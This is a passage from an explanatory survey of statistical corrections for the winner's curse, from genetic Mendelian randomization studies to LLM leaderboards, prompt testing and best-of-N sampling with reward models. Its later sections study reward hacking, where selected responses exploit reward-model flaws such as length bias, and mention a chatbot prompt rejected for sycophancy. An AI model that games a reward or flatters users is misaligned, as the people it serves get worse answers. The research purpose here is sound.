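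| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4% | IVW | 0.182 | 0.023 | 87% | 40 |
| 4% | RIVW | 0.200 | 0.022 | 95% | 148 |
| 4% | Three samples | 0.200 | 0.020 | 95% | 99 |
| 20% | IVW | 0.182 | 0.011 | 57% | 200 |
| 20% | RIVW | 0.200 | 0.010 | 94% | 509 |
| 20% | Three samples | 0.200 | 0.009 | 96% | 452 |

The winner's curse caused most of the shortfall in the IVW estimates. A three-sample IVW estimate at the genome-wide threshold, with no correction for measurement error, averaged 0.195 or 0.196.

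A test on real data used two separate GWASs of the same trait as exposure and outcome, so the true causal effect should be 1. The second trait tested was HDL cholesterol.

| Trait | Exposure data | Outcome data | IVW | RIVW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BMI | UK Biobank | GIANT | 0.79 | 1.03 |
| BMI | GIANT | UK Biobank | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| HDL | UK Biobank | Global Lipids | 0.92 | 1.02 |
| HDL | Global Lipids | UK Biobank | 0.92 | 1.04 |

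All four IVW intervals excluded 1. The RIVW intervals included it in three cases, but the second BMI estimate was significantly too high.

The method raised the estimated odds ratio for BMI and hospitalization with COVID-19 from 1.25 to 1.60. The true value is unknown, but one would expect removing the two biases to increase the estimate.

### What the noise costs

Correction loses the most precision for variants near the threshold. A variant with μ = 4.06 has a 50% chance of selection, and its corrected z has a variance of about 2.3, compared with 1 for an estimate from a fresh sample of the same size. For a variant far above the threshold, the corrected and fresh-sample estimates are almost equally precise.

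The noise also makes selection less accurate. At the same λ, the power to select a variant with μ = 5 falls from 83% to 80%. More variants with no effect are selected, about 57 instead of 10 in the low-heritability simulation. This increase accounts for nearly all the extra variants that RIVW selected there compared with the three-sample design.

In that simulation, the RIVW confidence interval was only 7% longer than the three-sample interval, roughly the effect of losing 13% of the data. The three-sample design, however, needed an additional GWAS of 100,000 people. The RIVW interval was slightly shorter than the ordinary IVW interval, because removing the bias makes it safe to use a looser threshold and so include more variants.

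In the real data, RIVW's standard errors were 1.6 to 2.3 times those of IVW. IVW can therefore look more powerful, but its narrow intervals in the same-trait tests were centred on the wrong value.

The estimate also depends on the random draw, so two analysts with the same data can get different answers. Ma and colleagues offer a smoothed version that includes every variant, weighted by its probability of selection, P. This removes the dependence on the draw, and in the low-heritability simulation it shortened the interval from 0.087 to 0.082. Varying η between 0.4 and 1 made little difference in their simulations.

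### Variants with other effects on the outcome

Many variants affect the outcome through pathways other than the exposure (pleiotropy). If these direct effects average zero and are unrelated to the variants' effects on the exposure, they only add noise to the RIVW estimate. Direct effects that tend to go in one direction bias the estimate.

Egger regression allows for a nonzero average by adding an intercept, m, to the relation between the two sets of effects:

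Γ̂ = m + βĝ + error

The slope β is the causal effect. Su, Ma and colleagues (2026) combine this regression with randomized selection in *Rerandomized Egger estimator in two-sample summary-data Mendelian randomization*. They estimate the slope as the weighted covariance of g̃ and Γ̂ divided by the weighted variance of g̃, with the part of that variance due to measurement error subtracted. In simulations where the direct effects tended to be positive, the other methods were often biased by more than 10%, while the new estimator had little bias and the smallest standard deviation. In the same-trait tests, its results were close to those of RIVW, with slightly wider intervals because it also estimates the intercept. They advise using it with at least about 200 selected variants.

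The method still assumes that the direct effects are unrelated to the effects on the exposure. Whether this holds can depend on which letter researchers count at each position. Counting the other letter reverses the sign of both effects, which can change the slope of a line fitted with an intercept but not of one fitted through zero. When Su and colleagues reversed the coding of half the variants in simulations with directional effects, their estimator became about as biased as RIVW.

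Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Winner's Curse Free Robust Mendelian Randomization with Summary Data*, try to remove the invalid variants instead. After randomized selection, their algorithm searches for the set of variants that best fits a single causal effect with no direct effects, using a penalty to determine how many to keep. They prove that the estimate is consistent even if the set still includes some variants with small direct effects.

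### When the samples overlap

The methods above assume that the exposure and outcome GWASs share no participants. If they overlap, the errors in ĝ and Γ̂ have correlation ρ, and selecting on the exposure also biases the outcome effects. Measured in standard errors, the outcome bias is ρ times the exposure bias. For example, if ρ is 0.2 and selection inflates a variant's exposure effect by 1.9 standard errors, it also inflates the outcome effect by 0.38 standard errors.

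Liu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneously accounting for the winner's curse and sample structure in Mendelian randomization*, correct the exposure and outcome effects with the same random draw. They subtract ρD/η standard errors from each outcome effect, and subtract ρvσ_Xσ_Y from each product g̃Γ̂ to remove the remaining covariance. They estimate ρ from the summary statistics of the two full scans. The method also accounts for any such correlation caused by population differences that a GWAS has not fully adjusted for.

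To check for false positives, they paired 53 exposures with five outcomes that the exposures shouldn't affect (four natural hair colours and how easily the skin tans). Across the 265 pairs, both IVW and RIVW produced too many small p-values, while the new method's p-values were well calibrated. The new method also gave a BMI estimate close to 1, compared with 1.19 from RIVW. Like RIVW, it requires direct effects to average zero, so it doesn't replace the Egger version.

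Liu and colleagues then estimated the effect of BMI on blood pressure, using UK Biobank for both GWASs, and on coronary heart disease, using outcome data from a separate consortium.

| Outcome | ρ | IVW | RIVW | Corrected for overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Systolic blood pressure | 0.20 | 0.129 | 0.186 | 0.106 |
| Diastolic blood pressure | 0.28 | 0.207 | 0.296 | 0.199 |
| Coronary heart disease | 0.07 | 0.469 | 0.419 | 0.395 |

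For blood pressure, the uncorrected IVW estimates are closer to the fully corrected ones than the RIVW estimates are. Inflated exposure effects bias the IVW estimate downward, while the shared errors bias it upward. RIVW removes only the first bias, so it can do worse than no correction when the samples overlap heavily.

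## Correcting the top score on language model leaderboards

A language model leaderboard is much like a genetic scan. Researchers run many models on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks, and rank them by average score. With a few hundred tasks, that score only estimates how well a model would do on all tasks of that kind, and the top model has usually been lucky in the tasks included. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) cite Zöllner and Pritchard's work on genetic scans as an earlier case of the same bias and correct for it with a variant of the bootstrap.

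### Luck in the draw of tasks

If a model would solve a share p of all tasks of a given kind, its score on N of them has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N). On SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix 500 real software problems from 12 code repositories, so a score of 79% has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. In a February 2026 snapshot, the top two entries tied at 79.2% and the third scored 78.8%.

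Tasks in a benchmark correspond to people in a genetic scan. Leaderboards have no significance threshold, so the overestimation is entirely ranking bias, and a conditional likelihood has no threshold to condition on. The errors are correlated because every model attempts the same tasks. An easy set of tasks raises all the scores together without changing their order, so only luck that the models don't share affects which model ranks first.

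### Resampling fewer tasks than the benchmark has

Xu and colleagues use the m-out-of-N bootstrap, which draws fewer tasks than the benchmark contains:

1. Draw m of the N tasks at random with replacement. The default is m = N^0.9, or 268 tasks for a benchmark of 500.
2. Recalculate every model's score on those tasks and rank the models again.
3. Take the model that now comes first, and subtract its score on the full benchmark from its score in the resample.
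4. Repeat 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(m/N) and subtract the result from the top score.

The last step is needed because a score on m tasks is noisier than a score on N tasks by a factor of √(N/m). On SWE-bench Verified, the model that wins a resample scores on average about 1.5 points higher on it than on the full benchmark. Multiplying by √(m/N) = √(268/500), or 0.73, gives a correction of 1.1 points for first place.

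An ordinary bootstrap (m = N) corrects too little when the leaders are nearly tied because, as in a genetic scan, it treats luck in the original data as real. If one of two equally good models leads by two points, its expected lead in each resample is also two points, so it often wins without further luck and the average excess is too small. A larger benchmark doesn't solve this, because the lucky lead and the resampling noise shrink at the same rate. Drawing fewer tasks makes the noise large compared with the lead, so the two models win about equally often, as they should.

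When all the models are equally good, the calculation for the genetic bootstrap carries over, except that resampling adds an error variance of N/m squared standard errors instead of 1. This gives

share of bias removed = 1 / √(1 + m/N)

The correction is expected to remove 71% of the excess in the winner's score with the ordinary bootstrap, 81% with resamples of 268 of the 500 tasks, and 96% with resamples of 41. Simulations by Xu and colleagues agree closely. With two models only half a point apart, the winner's score was 1.23 points too high on average, and resamples of 268 tasks reduced the error to 0.22 points. In a separate run, resamples of 41 tasks reduced it from 1.26 points to 0.05.

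However, small resamples also hide real differences between models. When one model was truly 10 points better, the winner's score was too high by less than 0.01 points, but the correction still subtracted 0.18 points with 268 tasks and 0.82 with 41.

The default of N^0.9 is a compromise between these errors. Xu and colleagues prove that, for groups of exactly tied models, the remaining bias becomes negligible relative to the original as N grows, provided m/N shrinks to zero. With the default, m/N shrinks so slowly that it would take ten billion tasks to reach 0.1. On real benchmarks, the method therefore improves on the ordinary bootstrap but does not remove all the bias.

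### Why the correction belongs to a rank

The correction for first place is an average over the models that come first in the resamples. It estimates how much luck usually inflates the top score on this leaderboard, so the same model would get a different correction if it had finished fourth. Repeating step 3 for second place, third place and so on gives a correction for every rank. Scores near the bottom tend to be too low, so their corrections can raise them.

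The top score doesn't always need the largest correction. On the combined tasks of LiveBench, a general benchmark, the leader won 99% of the resamples and its correction was only 0.12 points, but several models competed for second place. When Xu and colleagues ranked the models on half the tasks and checked them on the other half, on average the first-place score was 0.24 points too high and the second-place score was 3.98 points too high.

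Tied models each get the average of the corrections for the places they occupy. The two leaders on SWE-bench Verified are tied, so each drops 0.9 points, from 79.2% to 78.3%. The third entry drops 0.6 points, so it trails the leaders by 0.1 points instead of 0.4.

### Fourteen benchmarks

Across 14 benchmarks, the first-place correction ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded one point in seven. The table shows six of them.

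| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | Corrected | Models in leading tier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2 | 78.3 | 13 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7 | 71.2 | 9 |
| Tau2 Airline (customer service) | 50 | 7 | 69.0 | 65.9 | 5 |
| Tau2 Telecom (customer service) | 114 | 7 | 98.2 | 98.1 | 1 |
| WildBench (real user requests) | 988 | 63 | 79.8 | 79.7 | 2 |
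| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8 | 82.9 | 19 |

The two largest corrections are for the benchmarks with only 50 tasks. For closely matched models, the bias is proportional to 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many tasks. Xu and colleagues estimate that SWE-bench Verified would need about 2,500 tasks to reduce the expected inflation to half a point, and 63,000 to reduce it to a tenth of a point.

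The last column comes from the same resamples. For each model, Xu and colleagues find the range that covers the middle 80% of its ranks, and group neighbouring models into a tier if their ranges all share at least one rank. On SWE-bench Verified, the two leaders each came first in about 30% of the resamples and the third entry in 26%. The leading tier has 13 models, or 24 if the ranges cover 95% instead of 80%.

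In 2025, the top score on this benchmark rose 13 times, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. An increase that small is weak evidence of a better model, though the seven improvements may still be real, since the records they beat were inflated too.

Other researchers also report uncertainty about ranks. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) recommends confidence intervals for ranks rather than scores, and bases the rank intervals on hypothesis tests between models. Some leaders are clearly ahead. In *TraceDance* (2026), which compares nine models on 107 small benchmarks built from records of AI agents at work, Claude Opus 4.8 came first in 99.9% of resamples, but the order of the next four models was uncertain.

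### Testing the correction

To test the method on real data, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark's tasks in half at random, 200 times. They ranked and corrected the models on one half and measured the same models on the other. Averaged over the 14 benchmarks, the first-place error fell from 2.38 points to 0.73. (With half the tasks, the original error is about 1.4 times what it would be on the full benchmark.)

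The correction reduced the first-place error on 12 of the 14 benchmarks. The exceptions were Tau2 Telecom and the combined LiveBench, which both have a clear leader whose score needed almost no correction. On LiveBench instruction following, the method corrected too little and left 3.22 of the 7.83 points of error.

Xu and colleagues also compared four corrections on 100 simulated leaderboards with known true scores, modelled on SWE-bench Verified. The table gives the results for first place, in percentage points.

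| Correction | Average error | Root mean squared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.41 | 1.97 |
| Empirical Bayes | 1.10 | 1.75 |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 0.46 | 1.62 |
| m-out-of-N bootstrap | 0.21 | 1.55 |
| Sample splitting | 0.06 | 1.64 |

Sample splitting removed nearly all the bias, but its corrections varied more from one leaderboard to the next. The weak result for empirical Bayes applies to one simple version, which fits a single smooth curve to the abilities of all 173 models. Those abilities vary widely, so a high score is plausible under the fitted curve and the method shrinks it very little, even though the top models are close together.

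The method assumes that tasks are independent draws, but problems from the same repository may suit the same models. When Xu and colleagues allowed results within each repository to be correlated, the correction to the top score on SWE-bench Verified barely changed, but the leading tier shrank from 13 models to four. The size of that tier is therefore much less certain than the correction.

### Errors that resampling cannot find

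The bootstrap corrects only for luck in the draw of tasks. It cannot detect contamination, where a model saw the tasks during training, because the model's score is then too high in every resample. It also cannot detect whether the benchmark measures the wrong skill. Keeping the tasks private helps prevent contamination but does not remove the winner's curse.

Developers can also tune their systems against the benchmark by trying many prompts on its tasks and submitting only the best. The leaderboard then shows one entry, and a bootstrap over the entries can't account for the unsubmitted attempts. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls this adaptive benchmarking. In one of its simulations, every prompt had the same true score of 59.6% and the benchmark had 500 tasks. Reporting the best of three prompts inflated the score by 1.5 points, and reporting the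 best of 50 inflated it by 4.0. A team that tried 50 prompts beat a team that tried three in 94% of runs.

The SIREN method starts from a fixed shortlist of prompts and a set of tasks that the developers did not use for tuning. It repeatedly splits those tasks in half, uses the scores on one half to weight the prompts, and calculates their weighted average score on the other half. The weights vary smoothly with the scores because, if the method picked a single winner, a small change in the data could switch the winner when prompts are nearly tied. In simulations with two prompts, 95% confidence intervals based on picking a winner covered the true value as little as 89.8% of the time. With smooth weights, coverage stayed between 93.7% and 96.0%.

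The benefit is harder to see on real data. Zhang and colleagues tuned prompts for 11 models on mathematics and law questions, and the best prompt's score was 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value on average. But that reference is the expected score of a prompt drawn at random using SIREN's weights, which are nearly equal. A prompt that scores 40% gets only about 11% more weight than one that scores 30%. Much of the gap is therefore the difference between the best prompt and a typical one. When they compared each method's estimate with the fresh-data score it was meant to estimate, the average error was 0.22 points for the uncorrected winner and 0.24 for SIREN.

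### Shrinking the winners of prompt tests

In *SAGE*, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) used empirical Bayes to correct the estimated effects of a series of winning prompts. Their system improves the prompt of Ash, a mental-health chatbot. In each cycle, AI agents study recent conversations and write new prompts, and the system tests up to three of these on real users for about 48 hours. If any of them increases the share of users who return the next day, the one that increases it most replaces the old prompt.

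After eight cycles, multiplying the measured gains together gave a total improvement of 29.4%. Each gain came from the test that had selected the prompt, so Zhu and colleagues fitted a normal prior to the results of all 19 candidate prompts, including the losers. The prior had a mean of 1.02% and a standard deviation of 1.88%, while the average standard error of a test was 3.05%. With so much noise, the three largest gains shrank by about half or more, and the smaller ones by less:

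| Cycle | Measured gain | Standard error | Corrected gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5.91% | 5.00% | 1.63% |
| 5 | 5.12% | 2.43% | 2.56% |
| 8 | 6.53% | 3.07% | 2.53% |

The corrected total was 13.2%, with a 95% interval of 4.4% to 22.7%. Simulating the selection in each cycle and subtracting the average bias gave a similar total of 11.1%, but the simulation used the same prior.

Both figures depend on the prior's mean, which 19 noisy tests don't determine well. The correction moves each gain toward that mean, 1.02%, rather than zero, and seven gains of 1.02% would add up to more than 7%. If the prior had the same spread but a mean of zero, the corrected total would be about 7.7%.

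Shrinkage also doesn't show whether more returning users means better support. Zhu and colleagues therefore check every candidate for unsafe replies and for sycophancy, a tendency to flatter or agree with the user. In the fourth cycle, they rejected a prompt that asked for shorter replies. Its effect on return visits was acceptable, but 13.8% of its messages were sycophantic, compared with 2.7% for the existing prompt.

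## Choosing the best of N responses with a learned reward

The kind of selection that happens on a leaderboard can also happen each time someone asks a language model a question. In best-of-N sampling, a system generates N responses to one prompt, scores each with a reward model and returns the one with the highest score. The winning score is usually too high, for the same reason that the top estimate in a genetic scan is. A more serious problem is that the returned responses can get worse as N increases beyond some point.

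A reward model is usually a language model that outputs a single number instead of text. Developers train it on pairs of responses in which someone has marked the better one, so that the preferred response tends to get the higher score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that best-of-N needs no further training and works with almost any language model, but that a flawed reward model can make the result worse.

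### Responses as variants

The parts of a genetic scan correspond to those of best-of-N as follows.

| Genetic scan | Best-of-N |
| --- | --- |
| Variant | Response |
| Estimated effect | Reward score |
| True effect | True quality |
| Error from the particular people in the sample | Error of the reward model on that response |
| Standard error | Usually unknown |
| New sample of people | Fresh human judgement, or a check of the answer |

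Geneticists want to know how large an effect is, while a best-of-N system only has to return a good response. Berman and colleagues make a similar distinction for randomized experiments: someone who picks the best treatment has nothing to regret, however badly they estimated its effect. A proof in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) establishes that a reward model that ranks every response correctly is optimal for best-of-N, whatever numbers it assigns. (This doesn't carry over to training a language model on the scores, where a less accurate reward model can do better.)

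### Normal errors of equal size

Suppose the score S of a response is its true quality Q plus an independent error E:

S = Q + E

Let Q and E both be normal with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1, so that scores have a standard deviation of √2. Write κ for the average of the largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 2.51 for N = 100. The top score then averages √2 × 2.51 = 3.55. Quality and error contribute equally to the variance of the scores, so on average each makes up half of any given score, and the chosen response has an average quality of 1.77. In general,

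expected quality of the pick = σ × ρ × κ

where σ is the standard deviation of quality and ρ is the correlation between score and quality, here 0.71.

| N | Top score | True quality of the pick | Best quality among the N |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

In this model, as N grows, the top score overestimates the chosen response's quality by more, but the true quality also rises. Picking the top-scoring response is therefore still a reasonable way to choose, even though the winner's curse makes its score a poor forecast of quality. The gains diminish as N grows, and *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) treats the choice of N as a trade-off between a higher reward and the resources needed to generate more responses.

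Halving every score would correct the forecast, lowering it from 3.55 to 1.77. It wouldn't change the order of the responses, so the system would still return the same response. As with genetic variants, shrinkage can reorder candidates only if some have noisier scores than others.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) applies the same formula to language models that rewrite their own instructions. Hu and Tang trace the formula to the breeder's equation, which predicts how much the offspring of selected plants or animals will improve. In each round, a model wrote four new versions of its instructions, and the loop compared them on a set of tasks. When Hu and Tang picked winners on 16 tasks, the winner's advantage over the average candidate was only 1% to 51% as large on other tasks, depending on the setting. Shrinking the measured advantages brought their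 average within 0.6 percentage points of the true average, compared with 5.0 points without shrinkage.

Better forecasts did not lead to better choices in these experiments. In 32 pairs of complete runs with 16 tasks, one rule accepted a new version only if its Bayesian estimate was positive, while the other accepted any version with a higher score. The first rule ended 2.1 points below the second, a difference that chance could explain.

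A reward model's errors may not average out over more tasks the way errors from a small set of tasks do, because they can depend on features of the response.

### Why more samples can make the result worse

In practice, accuracy often rises with N and then falls. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the chosen responses score well by exploiting flaws in the reward model. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, worked out when it can happen. Rank all possible responses to a prompt by score, from u = 0 for the lowest to u = 1 for the highest, and let q(u) be the average true quality at rank u. All N responses fall below rank u with probability uᴺ, so the rank of the top one has density Nuᴺ⁻¹, and

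expected quality of the pick = ∫₀¹ q(u) N uᴺ⁻¹ du

As N grows, the weight shifts to the highest ranks. The pick comes from the top 1% of responses 47% of the time at N = 64 and 99% of the time at N = 512. Gui and colleagues prove that expected quality can fall with N only if q decreases somewhere.

If the errors are normal and equal in size, q never decreases, for the same reason that the posterior mean never decreases as a genetic variant's z-statistic rises.

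Other kinds of error do not guarantee this. Suppose half the responses to a maths problem are correct, and correct ones score one point higher on average. The table gives the probability that a response with a given score is correct. In the first three columns, correct and wrong responses have the same error distribution, with a scale of 1. In the last column, errors are normal, with a standard deviation of 1 for correct responses and 1.5 for wrong ones.

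| Score | Normal | Laplace | Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | Normal, wrong responses vary more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% | 69% |
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% | 60% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% | 12% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% | under 0.1% |

More samples produce higher winning scores, so increasing N means moving down the table. With normal errors, higher scores are stronger evidence that a response is correct. The Laplace distribution has exponential tails, so each extra point makes correct and wrong responses rarer by the same factor, and the probability that the response is correct stays at 73%. Student's t has heavy tails, where very large errors are common enough that a one-point advantage hardly matters, so the probability falls back toward 50%, the result of choosing at random.

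Gui and colleagues prove that these three patterns hold whenever true quality has an upper and lower limit and the errors are independent of it. With heavy-tailed errors, quality may not fall until N is very large. In their simulations with up to 512 responses, quality fell when the errors followed t distributions with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom but not with 30, although the theory predicts that it would eventually fall in that case too.

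Errors of unequal size can do more damage than heavy tails, because they can push the result below random choice. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring correct response and the highest-scoring wrong one. If both kinds of score are normal, accuracy first rises and then falls when two conditions hold:

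- correct responses have the higher mean score, μ_c > μ_w
- wrong responses have the larger standard deviation, σ_w > σ_c

The difference in means matters most at small N and the difference in spread at large N. The top wrong score roughly catches up with the top correct one at

N* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

This approximates the crossing point and does not give the exact N with the highest accuracy. In the last column of the table, N* is about 7. If wrong responses had a standard deviation of 1.2 instead of 1.5, N* would be about 270,000, so a small change in the spread can determine whether accuracy ever falls in practice.

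Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model, mostly in mathematics and programming. Correct responses scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong ones often varied more. They also developed an early stopping rule that fits two normal curves to the scores so far and estimates N* from them. The rule improved accuracy where too many samples lowered it, but not where accuracy kept rising with more samples. It requires no training on correct answers, but it assumes that the curve with the higher mean represents correct responses.

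A reward model can systematically overrate responses with a certain feature, such as length. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) explains that an error affecting all responses equally is harmless because it leaves their order unchanged. The danger comes from rare responses that are overrated. If one response in a thousand exploits a flaw, the chance of drawing at least one such response is about 1% with ten samples and 63% with a thousand.

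Suppose a reward model orders responses perfectly except that the top 1% by score are worthless. For the rest, true quality equals rank, so q(u) = u. The integral gives an expected quality of 0.49 at N = 1, 0.81 at N = 10 and 0.36 at N = 100. Yet this reward model would order about 98% of randomly chosen pairs correctly, so it would score very well on an ordinary accuracy test. Gui and colleagues prove that a flaw confined to the top share δ of responses can change expected quality by at most Nδ times the range of quality. A test with 32 responses per prompt therefore gives little information about a flaw in the top 0.1%.

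They looked for failures in public data with 32 responses to each prompt, covering 13 reward models and five tasks. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top eighth of responses by score were worse than average. All six involved short Python programs. With the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at N = 2 and had dropped 5.9 points by N = 32. With three other reward models, accuracy began to fall as soon as the system chose by score, and it fell 8 to 17 points in total.

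### A penalty for unfamiliar responses

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, found that choosing from more answers eventually lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level maths problems. They generated up to 512 answers per problem with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, and chose among them with a reward model from the OpenAssistant project. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512.

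Gui and colleagues found no significant fall on the same benchmark with four reward models and up to 256 answers. Yu and colleagues used small reward models, which may explain the difference.

To prevent the fall, Yu and colleagues subtract a penalty from the score of unusual responses. A reward model converts a response into a long list of internal numbers, called features, before it produces a score. They trained a second network to predict these features, using the language model's own answers to GSM8K training problems. This network predicts well for typical responses and badly for unfamiliar ones, so its error measures how unusual a response is:

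adjusted score = reward score − λ × squared prediction error

Yu and colleagues call their penalty "caution". Some reinforcement learning methods instead use the same kind of error as a bonus, called "curiosity", to encourage exploration.

The table shows the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512. MATH-500 has harder maths problems, and BigBench-Hard covers many kinds of reasoning.

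| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty raised the peak by 3.3 points and removed most of the decline after it. It also helped on the other two benchmarks, although Yu and colleagues had trained the second network only on GSM8K. On those benchmarks, choosing the most typical response without using the reward model worked best, which suggests that the model's scores made selection worse there.

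The penalty's weight affected accuracy but didn't need fine tuning. In a separate GSM8K test, accuracy at N = 512 rose from 71.2% with no penalty to 80.2% at a weight of 0.6 and 81.0% at 0.8. Predicting a random network's features instead of the reward model's gave only 74.9% at a weight of 0.8. Larger predictors that reproduced the features more accurately did slightly worse, probably because they also predicted the features of unfamiliar responses well.

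In one example, the answer that the reward model scored highest among 1,000 was long and wrong, and did not give the final answer in the required format. The penalty moved it down to 996th place. In another example, the penalty moved a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th place to first. The penalty doesn't check arithmetic, so part of the improvement may come from choosing answers with a familiar format.

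### The penalty compared with shrinkage

Both the penalty and shrinkage discount uncertain candidates. Yu and colleagues don't compare the two, but their formulas show how they differ. Shrinkage multiplies a score by a factor that depends on its error variance, while the penalty subtracts an amount that doesn't depend on the score. In the next table, true quality has a mean of zero and a variance of 1, and the penalty is the error variance times a weight. (This is a simplification, since Yu and colleagues' prediction error measures unfamiliarity and isn't an estimate of the error variance.)

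| Score | Error variance | After shrinkage | Penalty with weight 0.5 | Penalty with weight 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.25 | 2.0 |
| 4.0 | 3 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| −1.0 | 3 | −0.25 | −2.5 | −4.0 |

Shrinkage and the heavier penalty pick the response with a score of 2.5, but the lighter penalty picks the one with a score of 4.0. Shrinkage also raises a below-average score toward the mean, while the penalty lowers it further.

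If the errors average zero and their variances are known, choosing the response with the highest posterior mean gives the best expected quality, and adding a penalty can lower that quality but not raise it. Penalizing unfamiliar responses makes sense when their scores tend to be too high. Shrinkage toward a common mean doesn't correct that bias unless the analyst also models it.

Some Bayesian methods treat uncertainty as a reason to raise a score. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives one such rule for training language models. It averages exp(r/β) over the possible rewards r, where β controls how closely the trained model must stay to the original. For a normal distribution with mean m and variance s², this gives an effective reward of

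m + s² / (2β)

An uncertain response therefore gets a bonus, because the exponential gives more weight to the chance of a very high reward than to the equal chance of a very low one. So a Bayesian reward model doesn't necessarily discount uncertain responses.

Several Bayesian reward models do aim to reduce reward hacking, and *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes earlier ones that used uncertainty to limit it in best-of-N. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, put the prior inside the reward model. Their score is a sum over many hidden factors:

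reward = Σ θₖΦₖ

Here θₖ measures how strongly factor k is present in a response, and Φₖ is the weight of that factor, which is the same for all responses. Neither can be negative, and the priors favour values near zero, so the reward model has to fit people's preferences using few factors. Duan and colleagues expect this to remove misleading cues such as length. In a test where the worse responses were deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score was 0.488 for an ordinary reward model and 0.123 for theirs.

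They also tested best-of-N on 1,000 prompts, with N up to 405, and used scores from a larger "gold" reward model as a proxy for true quality. With Gemma-2-2B-it as the base model, the responses chosen using the ordinary reward model got the highest scores from that model but the lowest from the gold model. The responses chosen using the Bayesian model got the highest gold scores.

This evidence is weaker than a test against human judgement, because the gold model and the smaller models were trained on data from the same collection of preferences. Any bias common to that collection could affect all of them. Duan and colleagues also asked two experts to compare 50 pairs of responses. The experts preferred the Bayesian version 51% of the time and the original 31%, but the comparison tested a language model trained with the Bayesian reward rather than best-of-N.

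### What each genetic correction would need

Hu and Tang describe over-optimization of reward models as a counterpart of the winner's curse. The papers on best-of-N don't test the genetic corrections, so the comparisons below are inferences from how the corrections work, except for results attributed to a named paper.

A conditional likelihood correction requires a threshold and a standard error, and best-of-N normally has neither. A system that returned the first response above a fixed score would have a threshold. But if the standard errors were equal, the correction would keep the responses in the same order, so it could make the predicted quality of the chosen response more accurate without improving which response is chosen.

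To use the bootstrap, researchers would have to retrain the reward model on many resamples of the preference data, because the errors in its scores come from that data and from the training. Resampling the same N responses doesn't help, since each keeps its score. Developers sometimes train a few reward models and average their scores, an approach Duan and colleagues criticize for the resources it requires. Their comparison included an ensemble of three models trained with different random seeds. Disagreement between such models can reveal errors due to chance in training, but all three can learn the same bias if the people who labelled the data favoured long answers.

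Empirical Bayes methods require the size of the errors. Tweedie's formula, for example, uses their variance, but a typical reward model outputs only a score. Researchers can do without the variance if they have some responses of known quality. Gui and colleagues' curve q(u) gives the average true quality at each rank, so it can be used like a posterior mean without assuming normal errors.

They used half of each task's data to estimate the top of the curve. If the top four of 32 responses were worse than average, they chose a smaller N. They then tested the choice on the other half. Accuracy rose by 9.2 points in the six failing combinations and by 0.85 points over all 65. They could have identified the combinations at risk almost as well from how often the reward model ranked a correct response above a wrong one.

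Randomized selection adds random noise to every score before choosing, as Ma, Wang and Wu do for genetic variants. If the errors were independent and normal with a known standard deviation, a system could then give an unbiased forecast of the chosen response's quality. In the example with N = 100, however, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 would lower the average quality of the chosen response from 1.77 to 1.67, and users may never see the better forecast.

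Other changes to the selection rule are meant to pick better responses. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) introduced Best-of-Poisson, which draws the number of responses at random, and HedgeTune, which adjusts how strongly selection favors high scores. In its experiments, these hedged methods significantly outperformed standard best-of-N. They limit the search but don't estimate how much the winning score exceeds the true quality.

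Replication needs a second measurement with independent errors, and scoring a response again with the same reward model doesn't provide one. According to *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025), reward models that grade each step of a solution give identical scores every time, while language models that reason in writing before giving a verdict can reach different conclusions on different attempts. A majority vote over eight attempts raised one such language model's score for finding errors in maths solutions from 75.5 to 77.8 out of 100.

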